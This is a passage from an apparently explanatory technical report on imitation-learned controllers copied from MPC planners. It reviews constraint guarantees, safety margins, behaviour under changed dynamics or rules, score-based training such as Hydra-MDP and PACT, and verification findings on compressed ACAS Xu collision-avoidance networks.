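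For this example, the theorem gives a network about 666,000 units wide and 2,223 layers deep, with roughly 990 trillion parameters. Li and You then trained a network with 177 parameters and used mixed-integer programming, an exact search method, to prove that it was accurate enough. Its error was at most 0.000014 over all the states in question, well below the 0.00089 their design allowed. The theorem's network size is for the worst case, so it doesn't show that small networks fail.

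This check is stronger than Hertneck and colleagues' sampling because it covers every starting state in the chosen set. But it relied on an exact formula for the planner's policy, which had 115 linear pieces even in this two-variable example. Calculating the formula was impractical for a system of connected masses with 12 state variables, so Li and You estimated the constants from samples and tested their networks without certifying them.

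They also show that the tolerance can be looser far from the target, where the cost still falls despite a larger error. The network can therefore concentrate its accuracy near the target, so its required size grows much more slowly as engineers demand that the system settle closer to it.

### Copying how the planner reacts

The planner's actions in the recorded stop from 10 m/s are all 5 m/s², but its derivatives contain more information. They measure how its action would change if the state were slightly different. For the original planner, which brakes at $u = v^2/2d$, the derivatives are

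$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial v} = \frac{v}{d}, \qquad \frac{\partial u}{\partial d} = -\frac{v^2}{2d^2} .$$

A tenth of a second into the stop, the car has a speed of 9.5 m/s and 9.025 metres left, and the derivatives are 1.05 and $-0.55$. Suppose the student brakes too softly at first and arrives at 9.6 m/s with 9.02 metres left. A student that has matched the derivatives corrects its action to

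$$5 + 1.05 \times 0.1 + 0.55 \times 0.005 \approx 5.11 \text{ m/s}^2 ,$$

which is what the planner would do.

Taylor series imitation learning trains the student to match both the planner's actions and their derivatives. Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control*, set out its main guarantee and apply it to MPC. Let $e_0$ be the student's largest action error and $e_1$ its largest derivative error, both measured along the planner's own runs. Let $\gamma$ measure how far the planner's path can shift for each unit of error in its actions, and let $L_1$ be the fastest rate at which the derivatives change. If

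$$e_1 \le \frac{1}{4\gamma}, \qquad e_0 \le \min\left\{\frac{1}{16\gamma^2 L_1},\; \frac{1}{16\gamma}\right\},$$

and the errors are small enough for the planner to recover from them, the student's state stays within $8\gamma e_0$ of the planner's at every step. The result holds with high probability over the starting state. For $\gamma = 2$ and $L_1 = 5$, the derivative error can be up to 0.125 and the action error up to about 0.003, and the student then stays within 0.05 of the planner's path.

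This distance doesn't grow with the length of the run. The exponential lower bounds for imitation learning don't apply, because they concern students that learn from recorded actions without these derivatives. In the pair of systems that no single smooth student could control, the derivative of the expert's action with respect to $p$ is $-1.2$ in one system and $0.95$ in the other, so a single recorded derivative is enough to tell the systems apart.

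Unlike Hertneck and colleagues' test, this theorem requires accuracy only in the states the planner visits. The derivatives ensure that the student also reacts correctly to small departures from those states. In the numerical example, the planner itself would have to stay at least 0.05 inside every limit to keep the student from violating the constraints.

An MPC planner, unlike a human driver, can supply these derivatives. Engineers can calculate how the best action changes with the state by differentiating the planner's optimality conditions at each solution. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* adds the mismatch between the network's derivatives and the planner's to the training loss. On a simulated pendulum with 350 training states, this reduced the network's average and largest errors on those states and brought its closed-loop behaviour closer to the planner's. Better accuracy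 on each training state also means that engineers need fewer training states to meet a given error bound.

### Smoothing the planner with a barrier

The theorem requires the planner's derivatives to change gradually, but in ordinary linear MPC they jump at the boundaries between the policy's linear pieces. If the student switches pieces in a slightly different place, it responds wrongly to errors near that boundary. The braking planner also fails the condition, because its derivative with respect to distance is $-5/d$ during the recorded stop, and the magnitude of this grows without limit as the car approaches the wall.

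Barrier MPC removes the edges. It replaces each constraint $c(x,u) \ge 0$ with a term $-\mu \log c(x,u)$ in the planner's objective, which rises to infinity as the limit approaches. Consider again the planner that minimises $(z-2)^2$ subject to $z \le 1$. With a barrier, it minimises

$$(z-2)^2 - \mu \log(1-z),$$

which gives

$$z = 1 - \frac{\sqrt{1+2\mu} - 1}{2} .$$

The result is 0.95 for $\mu = 0.1$ and 0.995 for $\mu = 0.01$. A squared penalty on slack always leaves this planner slightly beyond the limit. A barrier makes the planner smoother and gives it a margin, because it always keeps the planner slightly inside the limit.

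Pfrommer and colleagues prove that for linear systems the barrier changes the planned actions by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\mu}$. The change can be that large when the unconstrained optimum lies exactly on the limit. For example, if the planner minimises $(z-1)^2$ with $z \le 1$, the barrier moves the solution inward by $\sqrt{\mu/2}$, or 0.07 for $\mu = 0.01$. When the constraint keeps the planner well away from the unconstrained optimum, as in the first example, the change is roughly proportional to $\mu$ and therefore much smaller.

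They also prove that the barrier doesn't increase the bound on how fast the planner's action can change with the state, and that the action's derivatives change at a limited rate. That rate rises as $\mu$ falls, so engineers have to choose between a planner that is easy to copy and one that stays close to the original.

Another way to smooth a planner is to average its actions over random nearby states. This ignores the constraints and can make the controller ineffective. Suppose the state doubles at every step unless the controller acts, and the planner's action is $-2x$, limited to between $-1$ and 1. If the average covers a wide enough range of states, the positive and negative actions almost cancel, so the smoothed controller does almost nothing and the state keeps doubling.

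Pfrommer and colleagues compared the barrier planner with the averaged planner on a system with a position and a speed, using 20 or 50 recordings of 20 steps each. At every level of smoothness they tried, students that copied the barrier planner stayed closer to their expert's path than students of the averaged planner did. The experiment didn't measure constraint violations, and the smoothness proofs cover only linear systems.

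### What the proofs assume

| Method | System | Where the student must be accurate | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hertneck and colleagues | Nonlinear | Along the student's own runs | A chosen share of random starts, with a chosen confidence |
| Alsmeier and colleagues | Nonlinear, with small random disturbances | Wherever the planner has a valid plan | Almost every such start, with probability 1 |
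| Li and You | Linear | Throughout a chosen set around the target | Every start in that set |
| Pfrommer and colleagues | Linear, with a barrier planner | Along the planner's runs, for actions and derivatives | Closeness to the planner's path, with high probability |

All four assume that engineers know the dynamics, that the student observes the full state, and that the constraints haven't changed since the planner produced the training data. Hertneck and colleagues' margin covers only the student's action errors, so wind or an inaccurate model would require an additional margin. Alsmeier and colleagues include disturbances of up to 0.001 in their margin, and they note that later work extended Hertneck and colleagues' approach to changing targets and imperfect models.

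The number of state variables limits some methods far more than others. Alsmeier and colleagues' training data have to fill the state space, so doubling the number of variables roughly squares the number of training states. Their reactor has four variables, and a system with eight similar ones would need about 40 trillion training states. This growth rules out the method for a network that takes camera images as input. Testing complete runs avoids this problem, but engineers still have to design a planner with a known tolerance and train a network that meets it.

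None of these proofs would cover a policy trained as LeCun describes, because his 2022 paper doesn't set a maximum imitation error or give the planner a safety margin large enough to absorb it. The world model is also learned, so its errors would use up part of any margin.

### What the margin costs

A planner with a margin rules out some safe states and actions. The car that treats the wall as 1 metre nearer can never park within a metre of it. The planner also rejects some starting states from which the car could stop. At 10 metres from the wall, the highest speed it accepts falls from 12.6 to 12 m/s.

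The margin can remove much more of the permitted range when errors grow along the plan. In both reactor examples, it removes roughly a quarter of the range by the last predicted step. Alsmeier and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated drone that moves up and down. The margin for the drone assumes that a deviation can grow by 5% at each step, so over a 30-step plan it reduces the permitted range of heights by 31% and the range of speeds by 37%. With the same settings, a 60-step plan would need a margin larger than the entire range, leaving no permitted states. A margin that accounts for corrective feedback can grow more slowly, but only if engineers can show that the feedback shrinks deviations.

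*Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) also warns that tightening constraints can make the controller too cautious and reduce its performance. Engineers can shrink the margin by training a more accurate student, but the number of training states required grows quickly. If Alsmeier and colleagues had halved their reactor's tolerance to 0.025 and left their other settings unchanged, they would have needed about 50 times as many training states, or 325 million.

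## What happens when the world or the rules change after training

The guarantees for copied controllers assume that the machine, its surroundings and its constraints stay as they were when the planner produced the training data. But roads get wet, drones pick up loads and cities lower speed limits. Such changes can take even an accurate student into unfamiliar states where, according to the fourth premise of the case against inheritance, nothing enforces the constraint.

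As long as a planner's model and constraints stay the same, it always gives the same action in the same state, even though it solves a new problem at every step. Replanning alone therefore doesn't make it adapt, and a perfect copy would respond to any change in the world exactly as the planner does. The planner's advantages over a policy trained to imitate it are that it works out an action in unfamiliar states, where the policy can only extrapolate, and that engineers can correct its model or constraints without retraining anything.

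Suppose the brakes on the car 10 metres from the wall deliver only 80% of what the controller requests. The planner, whose model still assumes full braking, requests 5 m/s² and gets 4. At each replan the car is going faster than predicted, so the planner requests more braking, but the request reaches the limit of 8 m/s² too late and the car hits the wall at 1.9 m/s. A student that has learned the planner's formula, $v^2/2d$, does the same. A student that has learned only "brake at 5" hits the wall at 4.5 m/s. If engineers add the 80% figure to the planner's model, the planner requests 6.25 m/s² from the start and stops the car in time, but both students still crash.

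A bad sensor makes the planner fail too. If the measured distance is 1 metre too long, both the planner and a faithful copy aim for a point 1 metre behind the wall and hit the wall at 3 m/s. The tutorial *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) says that MPC can adapt to new states and goals if its model is accurate enough and its solver finishes in time. MPC remains vulnerable to errors in the model and in the estimated state.

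### New starting states and new scenes

If only the starting state or the scene changes, the planner's model and constraints are still correct, so the planner needs no update as long as its sensors detect whatever is new. A student needs training data that cover the new situation, or it has to extrapolate correctly by luck.

Pereira, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *MPC-Inspired Neural Network Policies for Sequential Decision Making*, tested this with a simulated quadcopter that had to follow a figure of eight. They trained several students with DAgger to copy an MPC planner, then changed the conditions. The planner kept its original model throughout. These are the percentages of flights that succeeded:

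| Change | Planner | Copy using the current state | Copy using past states too | Copy that plans internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Displaced start | 100 | 14.0 | 93.8 | 66.0 |
| More noise in the controls | 100 | 7.8 | 100 | 96.7 |
| Arms half as long | 100 | 86.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Heavier craft | 100 | 0 | 0 | 97.5 |

A flight failed if it strayed too far from the target path, so the test measures tracking rather than whether the policy obeys a constraint. The simplest student matched the planner under the training conditions but failed in most flights from a displaced start. Access to past states prevented most of those failures. The last student still searches when it runs, simulating many action sequences with a model and cost function that it learned from the planner's actions.

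*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests seven learned driving systems on 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal where a pedestrian would normally cross. The success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the routes with something new. For PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives exact object positions from the simulator, it fell from 85% to 58%.

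A rule-based planner fell only from 97% to 95.3%, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle the new scenarios. This shows how well a planner can do after engineers update its rules, but not how the old version would have performed.

The learned systems sometimes failed even when they had information about the obstacles. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5% even though it received their positions. Another system, TransFuser++, correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road and drove into it at full speed. When the obstacle was a large wall, usually printed with a picture of a road, the four best systems went from nearly perfect scores to zero.

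A student that keeps a small planner handles new scenes more easily. In *VIGOR-MPC*, Trisovic, Rickenbach and colleagues (2026) raced such a student on tracks absent from its training, and its lap times were close to those of the long-horizon planner it learned from.

### Forced detours in Manhattan

In the best-known test of this kind, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict a taxi's next turn from its origin, destination and turns so far. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from the shortest paths between two points, the routes a planner would produce, so it in effect imitated a planner. The constraint was to turn only into streets that exist.

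Without interference, 99% of this network's routes were valid, and nearly all were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of its turns with random legal ones, always leaving a valid way to the destination. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, 69% of the routes were valid. That share fell to 8% when the chance was 10%, and to zero when it was 50%. A planner with the true map would have completed every route, because it can search again from wherever the taxi ends up.

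A network trained on random walks through the city did far better. Its routes were still valid 97% of the time with a 50% chance of a detour, and 74% of the time with a 75% chance. It was also larger and had about 30 times as many training routes. But size can't be the whole explanation, because an equally large network trained on 31 million near-shortest paths failed as badly as the first one.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their networks were very far from recovering the street map, but Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later showed in *World Modeling in Transformers* that this is wrong for the random-walk network. From its internal activity, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The network also uses this information, because when they edited its internal position to a different intersection, it usually chose the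 right turn for the new location. For the shortest-path network, they could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections.

The random-walk network's representation of an intersection makes legal turns more likely and illegal ones less likely. Premise 4 is too strong for this student, because training gave it a mechanism that favours the constraint even in unfamiliar places. The mechanism fails when the network no longer represents its location accurately. Thousands of intersections share a small part of its internal activity, and the signal for the current one weakens on long rides still far from their destination. Such states made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of one of the tests.

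Beckmann and colleagues repeated the harshest version of the detour test, which forces the network to take its least preferred legal turn three-quarters of the time. The network trained on random walks succeeded on 63.1% of rides, and on 71.9% when they artificially strengthened its position signal. Networks trained on shortest and near-shortest paths succeeded on 0.0% and 0.2%. Varied recordings can therefore teach a student the rule itself, but the student may still break it because it doesn't check each turn against the map as a planner would.

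### Heavier machines, wind and other new dynamics

In Pereira and colleagues' test with a heavier quadcopter, the planner succeeded on every flight even though its model had the wrong mass, but its average tracking cost rose from 8 to 22. Both copies that don't plan failed on every flight. A perfect copy would have flown as well as the planner, so these two probably failed because the extra weight took them to states where they imitated the planner badly.

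In other cases, the failure may come from a wrong physical model. Hose, Gräfe and Trimpe trained their copied controller to swing a pendulum upright on a moving cart, using one set of physical parameters. They then tried it on two real carts whose effective masses were about 70% and 100% higher, and it never got the pendulum upright on either. An exact planner with the same parameters would also have used the wrong masses for both carts, so this failure doesn't show that copying lost anything.

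Hose and colleagues measured each cart's parameters and used them to correct the student network's actions. With this correction, the same network swung up both pendulums and kept both carts within their limits. When they used the first cart's parameters on the second cart, the pendulum spun indefinitely or the cart broke its constraints. The correction took minutes to tune, whereas retraining would have required a new dataset, and the original had taken over 12,000 hours of processor time to generate.

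Engineers can also prepare for a change without measuring it, by copying a robust planner that leaves room for wind. In simulation, *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC* (2023) trained a student on a single demonstration from such a planner, plus extra states near the planned path where wind could push the machine. The student inherited the planner's robustness, which exceeded that of ordinary MPC. This works for disturbances the planner allowed for, but a stronger wind could push both the planner and the student over the limit.

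### Making the constraint an input

Engineers can give a student the limit as a numerical input, as *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* does in a type-1 diabetes controller. How well the student handles new limits depends on which values the training covers. Consider again the planner that minimises $(z-2)^2$ subject to $z \le b$, which always picks the smaller of $b$ and 2. If the training values of $b$ run from 2.5 to 4, the planner picks 2 every time. A student could fit these data perfectly by ignoring $b$, but it would then pick 2 when $b = 1$ and break the limit. More examples from the same range wouldn't help. If the values run from 0.5 to 1.5, the planner picks $b$ every time. A student that continues this pattern picks 3 when $b = 3$, which satisfies the limit but is a worse choice than 2. For the student to learn both responses, the training values need to include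 some below 2 and some above it.

The linear correction used by Hose and colleagues has the same weakness. At $b = 3$, the rate at which the planner's action changes with $b$ is zero, so the method would make no correction for a new limit of 1. Their theorem does not cover such cases because it assumes the active constraints stay the same.

Under that assumption, suppose the planner stays stable with action errors up to $\eta$, and the uncorrected copy's own error leaves a spare tolerance of $\epsilon$. If $e_\nabla$ is the largest error in the predicted rates and $L$ bounds the error of the straight-line correction per unit of change, the corrected student is stable whenever

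$$|\theta - \theta_{\text{nom}}| < \frac{\epsilon}{e_\nabla + L},$$

where $\theta$ is the parameter's real value and $\theta_{\text{nom}}$ its value in training. With a spare tolerance of 0.02 and $e_\nabla + L = 0.1$, the parameter can move by up to 0.2. A more accurate copy leaves more tolerance and so allows a larger change.

Policies sometimes succeed in tests beyond their training range. *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust, Adaptive Policies using Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation* (2023) gives a multirotor's policy an estimate of current conditions that is updated in flight. In wind that was 36% stronger than any in training and exerted a force of about half the robot's weight, the average position error was 6.1 centimetres. This is encouraging for quantities that vary smoothly, like wind force, but it is harder to extrapolate to a limit that suddenly starts to restrict the planner's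 action.

*Conditional Policy Generator for Dynamic Constraint Satisfaction and Optimization* (2025) gives its network a category label for the current constraint instead of a number. This suits a fixed list of rules, such as one for each type of road. The network learns each label from training examples, so a rule that isn't on the list still requires more training.

### Training for a worse world than the planner's

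A student can enter unfamiliar states because of its own errors or because an outside force pushes it there. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, treat these causes separately. To limit the student's errors, they train it to match the planner's derivatives as well as its actions. They also run an adaptive controller alongside the student, since outside forces could push even an error-free student into unfamiliar states. This controller predicts the next state, attributes the difference from the measured state to an unknown force, and adjusts the controls to cancel that force.

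The adaptive controller can't cancel everything, but under certain assumptions the distribution of states the machine reaches stays within some distance $\rho$ of the path that the nominal model predicts. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan train the student to match the planner under the worst distribution of states within $\rho$ of the planner's path, rather than only on the path itself. The recordings contain no actions for those nearby states, so the method estimates them from the planner's derivatives. An engineer with an MPC planner could instead get the actions by running the planner at those states.

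The training loss also penalises an action if the predicted next state $z$ comes too close to a limit. For $n$ limits of the form $c^\top z \le d$ and an accepted risk $\delta$ of breaking them, there is no penalty as long as

$$c^\top z + \frac{\|c\|\,\rho}{\sqrt{\delta/n}} \le d .$$

With two limits, a 10% risk, $\|c\| = 1$ and $\rho = 2$ centimetres, the student has to aim about 9 centimetres inside each limit.

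One test of the method used a simulated drone, with ten recorded flights as training data. The planner flew a circle of radius 0.8, and the drone's $x$ and $y$ coordinates were not allowed to exceed 0.8, so the planner's path touched both limits. A student that matched only the planner's actions and derivatives entered the unsafe region even without disturbances. With disturbances, it strayed further from the circle. The adaptive controller brought it closer again but didn't keep it out of the unsafe region. Only the student trained with the full method turned inwards near the limits and avoided them.

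The study plots these flights but doesn't report violation rates, so it doesn't show how reliable the method is. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan also chose $\rho$ by experiment instead of calculating it, so no proof covers the drone. The student's safety margin came from the limits in the training loss and wasn't inherited from the planner, whose path had no margin.

### Learning when to stop

A student could also hand over control in situations its training did not cover. An early example is *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control* (2018), which trained a network to copy an MPC planner and estimate its own uncertainty. The estimated uncertainty grew when larger objects corrupted the camera image, but with colour images it was also extremely sensitive to the object's colour.

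Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, prove a guarantee for this approach that holds however much the dynamics change. Their method needs recordings of the expert's states and actions in the training environment, and of its states alone in the new one. It then works as follows:

1. Keep every candidate policy that matches all the recorded actions.
2. Choose one of them to act.
3. Use the recordings from the new environment to choose a small group of the others as validators.
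4. Run the chosen policy until a validator would act differently, then stop.

For example, "always brake at 5 m/s²" and "brake at $v^2/2d$" both fit the recording of the original stop. Suppose a student policy drives using one rule and a validator checks it using the other. If the car starts 9 metres from the wall instead of 10, they disagree immediately, because the second rule gives 5.56 m/s². The student then hands over control while there is still plenty of room to stop.

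The guarantee limits how often the student stops in the training environment, and how much more it costs than the expert in the new environment before it stops. Let $n$ be the number of recordings from each environment, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $k = \lceil \log_2(5/\delta) \rceil$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the stopping rate and the extra cost, as a share of the highest possible cost of a run, are both at most

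$$6\sqrt{\frac{6k\ln|\Pi|}{n}} .$$

If a run's loss is 1 when it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, this bounds how much more often the student breaks the constraint before stopping than the expert does. The bound doesn't grow with the length of the run if the student uses the same network at every step. But to get both quantities down to 5% with a million candidates and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula requires about 10.7 million recordings from each environment.

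Goel and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Recordings of the expert in the new environment may not exist before deployment. The theorem also sets no useful limit on how often the student stops in the new environment, and after a large change it may stop in nearly every run. An engineer who can run the planner in the new environment could record its actions and simply retrain the student.

The car can also keep moving after the policy stops, and the basic guarantee ignores everything that happens from then on, including a crash. A second version of the guarantee includes the rest of the run, but it assumes that an expert can take over at any moment. For a policy that imitates a planner, that means keeping the slow planner available, and it may not produce an action in time.

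The main theorems also assume that the expert acts the same way in the same state before and after the change. This assumption holds for a heavier machine if the planner keeps its old model, but not for a new rule that changes what the planner would do. The validators also can't detect that a wall has moved if the student's only inputs are its speed and its position on the road. Goel and colleagues extend the method to experts that differ between the two environments, but the guarantee weakens as the experts disagree more often.

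The experiments used a practical approximation of the method and only 30 labelled recordings per task. After stopping, the student handed over to an expert trained in both environments. With a pendulum made 40% heavier, the handover recovered 99.8% of the score gap between the plain student and the expert. In the original pendulum environment, the student stopped in only 2.4% of runs. With a simulated walking robot's motor torque cut to 40%, the handover recovered 51% of the gap. These scores measure task performance, so they are only indirect evidence about constraints.

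Smaller changes were harder to detect. With the walker's torque at 60%, or with added wind, the method recovered only 11% to 14% of the difference. After a single shove at the start of a run, it recovered nothing, because the states that followed looked like the ones in training and so the validators did not disagree.

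## Giving the student the constraint itself

Engineers who copy their own planner already know its constraints, so the student doesn't have to infer them from recorded actions. The engineers can build the constraints into the training loss, the network's last layer, or a component that checks the student's actions as it runs. Keeping more of the planner after training reduces reliance on how the network extrapolates, but saves less computing time.

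### Learning the planner's scores

A planner compares many plans, but a recording of its actions contains only the plan it chose. The scores of the rejected plans give much more information about the constraint. If the planner brakes at 5 m/s², an action-matching loss penalizes 4.9 and 5.1 equally, even if only 5.1 is enough to stop before the wall. A student that learns which of them stops in time has to distinguish the two.

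Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, trained a driving network on scores of this kind. They took 700,000 four-second trajectories from a driving dataset and grouped similar ones to get up to 8,192 typical trajectories, which became the network's fixed list of candidate plans. They simulated each candidate in every training scene and scored it with the rules of an existing planner, PDM-Closed. The rules penalize causing a collision, coming too close to one, leaving the drivable area, giving an uncomfortable ride and making too little progress.

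The scoring used the true positions of the road and the other vehicles. The network had only camera images and laser scans, from which it learned to predict every score for every candidate. It also learned how close each candidate was to what a human driver did in that scene. When the network drives, it takes the candidate with the lowest value of

$$-\big(w_1 \log S_{\text{human}} + w_2 \log S_{\text{collision}} + w_3 \log S_{\text{road}} + w_4 \log (5 S_{\text{time}} + 2 S_{\text{comfort}} + 5 S_{\text{progress}})\big),$$

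where each $S$ is a predicted score between 0 and 1 and $S_{\text{time}}$ measures the time left before a possible collision. The logarithm makes a low score expensive. With $w_3 = 1$, a candidate with a road score of 0.01 pays a penalty of 4.6. The penalty is finite, though, so good scores elsewhere can still outweigh it.

These are the results for students with the same 8,192 candidates, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

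| Student | Collision score | Road score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers only | 97.2 | 89.1 | 80.9 |
| Imitation and learned scores | 97.9 | 91.7 | 83.0 |
| The same, with tuned weights | 98.1 | 96.1 | 85.7 |
| Imitation and one combined score | 97.5 | 88.9 | 80.2 |

Most of the improvement in the road score came from tuning the weights, which typically ended up much larger for the collision and road scores than for similarity to a human. So the network had to learn these scores and also give them more weight than imitation when it chose a plan. Learning one combined score didn't help, which Li and colleagues attribute to that score's irregular distribution.

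Their best system combined three versions with larger image networks and scored 91.0 overall, ahead of the 89.1 of PDM-Closed, which had the true positions. The planner's score may be too low because its implementation had a braking problem. The planner still had the higher road score, 99.8 to the student's 98.2, so a student can beat a planner overall while keeping one of its constraints less reliably.

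Training on scores also makes it easier to add a rule. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hydra-MDP++*, noticed that their network sometimes broke traffic rules, drifted from the lane's centre or changed its plan abruptly between frames. They wrote scores for these faults, applied them to the existing candidates and trained the network to predict them too, without new demonstrations. The score for driving in the right direction rose from 97.5 to 98.9 and the score for keeping to the lane from 65.5 to 67.2, while progress fell from 80.4 to 79.2. The student had to train again to learn rules that a planner would have applied as soon as they were written, and it learned them only partly.

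All these scores come from NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates a few seconds of driving while the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. A few seconds is too short for the student's errors to build up, so the scores are weak evidence about whether the student would stay on the road during a long drive.

### Penalising violations during training

If the student outputs an action or a path directly, engineers can add a penalty for violations to its loss. Cao and Borrelli's racing students trained with a squared penalty, which always leaves a small violation when the imitation loss pulls the other way. A proportional penalty doesn't have this flaw. Suppose again that the planner brakes at 4.6 m/s² in a state where only 5 or more is safe. Training then minimises

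$$\tfrac12 (u-4.6)^2 + \lambda\,(5-u) \quad \text{for } u<5,$$

and the best action is exactly 5 for any $\lambda$ of at least 0.4.

*PILOT* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses proportional penalties to train drones. The expert is an MPC planner that knows where every obstacle is, while the student has a short history of depth images. The student outputs a smooth path, and its loss adds penalties for exceeding the speed and acceleration limits and for passing too close to an obstacle. Computing the penalties requires the obstacles' true positions, but only during training.

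In simulation, the planner completed all 100 flights in each of six test arenas. The student completed all 100 in the two easiest arenas, 96 in a dense one and 83 in one with gaps 1.3 metres wide. The student took about 9 milliseconds per decision, and the planner about 55. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a student without the penalties, so it isn't clear how much the penalties contributed. A short memory mattered a lot, because a student that used only the latest image never got through the narrow gaps.

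A flight without a collision may still have broken a constraint. The planner was supposed to keep 0.75 metres from obstacles, but its slack let it come closer, and the student came closer still. In successful flights, the planner's closest approach averaged between 0.52 and 0.68 metres, depending on the arena, and the student's averaged between 0.39 and 0.46 metres.

The planner flew all the training flights, so the penalties applied only in states the planner reached. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that soft penalties don't guarantee anything under unfamiliar conditions.

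Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, add constraints to a policy that has already finished its ordinary training. They work with robot arms whose diffusion policies choose actions at random from a learned distribution $\mu$. Given a cost $c$ for unsafe behaviour, such as poking an object with the gripper, the policy they aim for is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s)\, e^{-\lambda c(s,a)} .$$

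This makes higher-cost actions less likely but doesn't rule them out. If the original policy is equally likely to choose a safe grip or an unsafe one with a cost of 1, the new policy chooses the unsafe grip 12% of the time when $\lambda = 2$ and 0.7% when $\lambda = 5$.

Wu and colleagues found that applying the full $\lambda$ at once badly damaged the robot's ability to do its tasks. They attribute this to the sudden change in behaviour, which takes the robot to states it never met in its original training. Its actions there are poor, and the method has no demonstrations or rewards to correct them, so further training doesn't repair the damage.

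PACT therefore raises $\lambda$ in small steps and retrains the policy after each one, on states the current policy reaches. Wu and colleagues prove that, with exact training, a step that adds a fraction $\Delta\eta$ of the full strength can shift the policy by at most $\Delta\eta$ times the range of the weighted costs. They measure the shift by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two distributions differ. With ten equal steps, the bound on each step is a tenth of the bound on a single jump.

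They tested this on four robot policies, each on seven simulated two-armed tasks. Across the four policies, the average share of runs without a violation rose from 32–41% to 41–65%. The robots also completed their tasks more often. This is a large improvement, but even the best policy still broke a constraint in about a third of its runs.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the states used for training. Across four tasks, an average of 71% of PACT's runs were free of violations. When Wu and colleagues used the same kind of loss on fixed recordings, this fell to between 40% and 46%, depending on who had made the recordings. Plain cloning reached 63% when it copied the actions of a policy steered by the safety costs as it ran. In Cao and Borrelli's racing experiment, too, plain imitation on states from a safer run recovered most of the benefit of their safety steps.

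### Compressing an aircraft's collision-avoidance table

ACAS Xu is a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers did the planning in advance, producing a table that scores five advisories (no alert, or a weak or strong left or right turn) for about 120 million combinations of distance, direction, speed and other variables. In flight, the system looks up the current state and picks the advisory with the highest score.

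The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the certified computers on existing aircraft. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, replaced it with neural networks that need about a thousandth of the storage. They trained the networks on the scores, which gave the networks much more to learn from than the table's choices alone would have.

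A network can score advisories accurately and still choose the wrong one, because the best two often score nearly the same. With ordinary squared error, a network gave the same turning advisory as the table 72% to 74% of the time. Julian and colleagues raised this to between 90% and 94% with an asymmetric loss, which penalises errors more heavily when they favour the wrong advisory.

The networks had particular trouble learning one of the table's rules, which lowers the score for ending an alert if the two aircraft, flying straight on, would pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The score jumps at that threshold, and the networks blurred the jump. Julian and colleagues took the rule out of the training data and calculated it exactly in flight instead. In simulation, this cut near collisions from 1,846 to 1,564 per 10 million encounters, compared with 1,472 for the table.

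The networks were worse at reproducing rules that the designers add after computing the table. For example, one adjustment lowers some scores after a strong turn so that the alert doesn't end too early. It changed the table's advisories as intended but had less effect on the networks', because the lopsided loss had widened the gap between the best advisory and the runner-up. After Julian and colleagues retrained the networks to account for the adjustments, the rate fell to 1,451, and the networks were on average as safe as the table.

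An average can hide particular encounters in which the system always fails. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched for such encounters in a set of 45 networks of the same kind. They started from every possible near collision, with the aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and no vertical separation. They then worked backwards, one second at a time, to check whether any flight that began outside the system's range could end there. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before giving them to the networks.

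Bak and Tran assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft turned the moment it received an advisory, and that the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. Even under these favorable assumptions, the search found near collisions, usually in less than a minute, and they happened again when Bak and Tran replayed them without the rounding.

In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the other's path when the system turned it back into danger. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input caused the switch.

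Random testing would probably have missed the rarer failures. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters in which the vertical gap was closing. In the near collisions that resulted, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a near collision at 964. They did prove that the system with rounding is safe when its own aircraft flies between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second.

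We can't blame all of these failures on the copying. Bak and Tran didn't test the original table, which also allowed near collisions in Julian and colleagues' simulations. In some of the failures, a slow aircraft started turning as soon as a fast one came within range, but that was already too late. A table with the same range would probably have failed in those cases too. The jump in the angle looks more like a problem with the networks. Whatever the cause, training on scores and doing well in millions of simulations did not make the system safe in every encounter.

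### A small planner as the last layer

A network can keep a constraint in unfamiliar states if its last layer is an optimiser. In differentiable MPC, the network takes the scene as input and outputs the targets and cost weights for a small planning problem. A solver then finds the best short plan, and the student takes the plan's first action. To train the network, engineers need to know how small changes in the targets or weights would affect this action, which they can calculate from the solver's optimality conditions.

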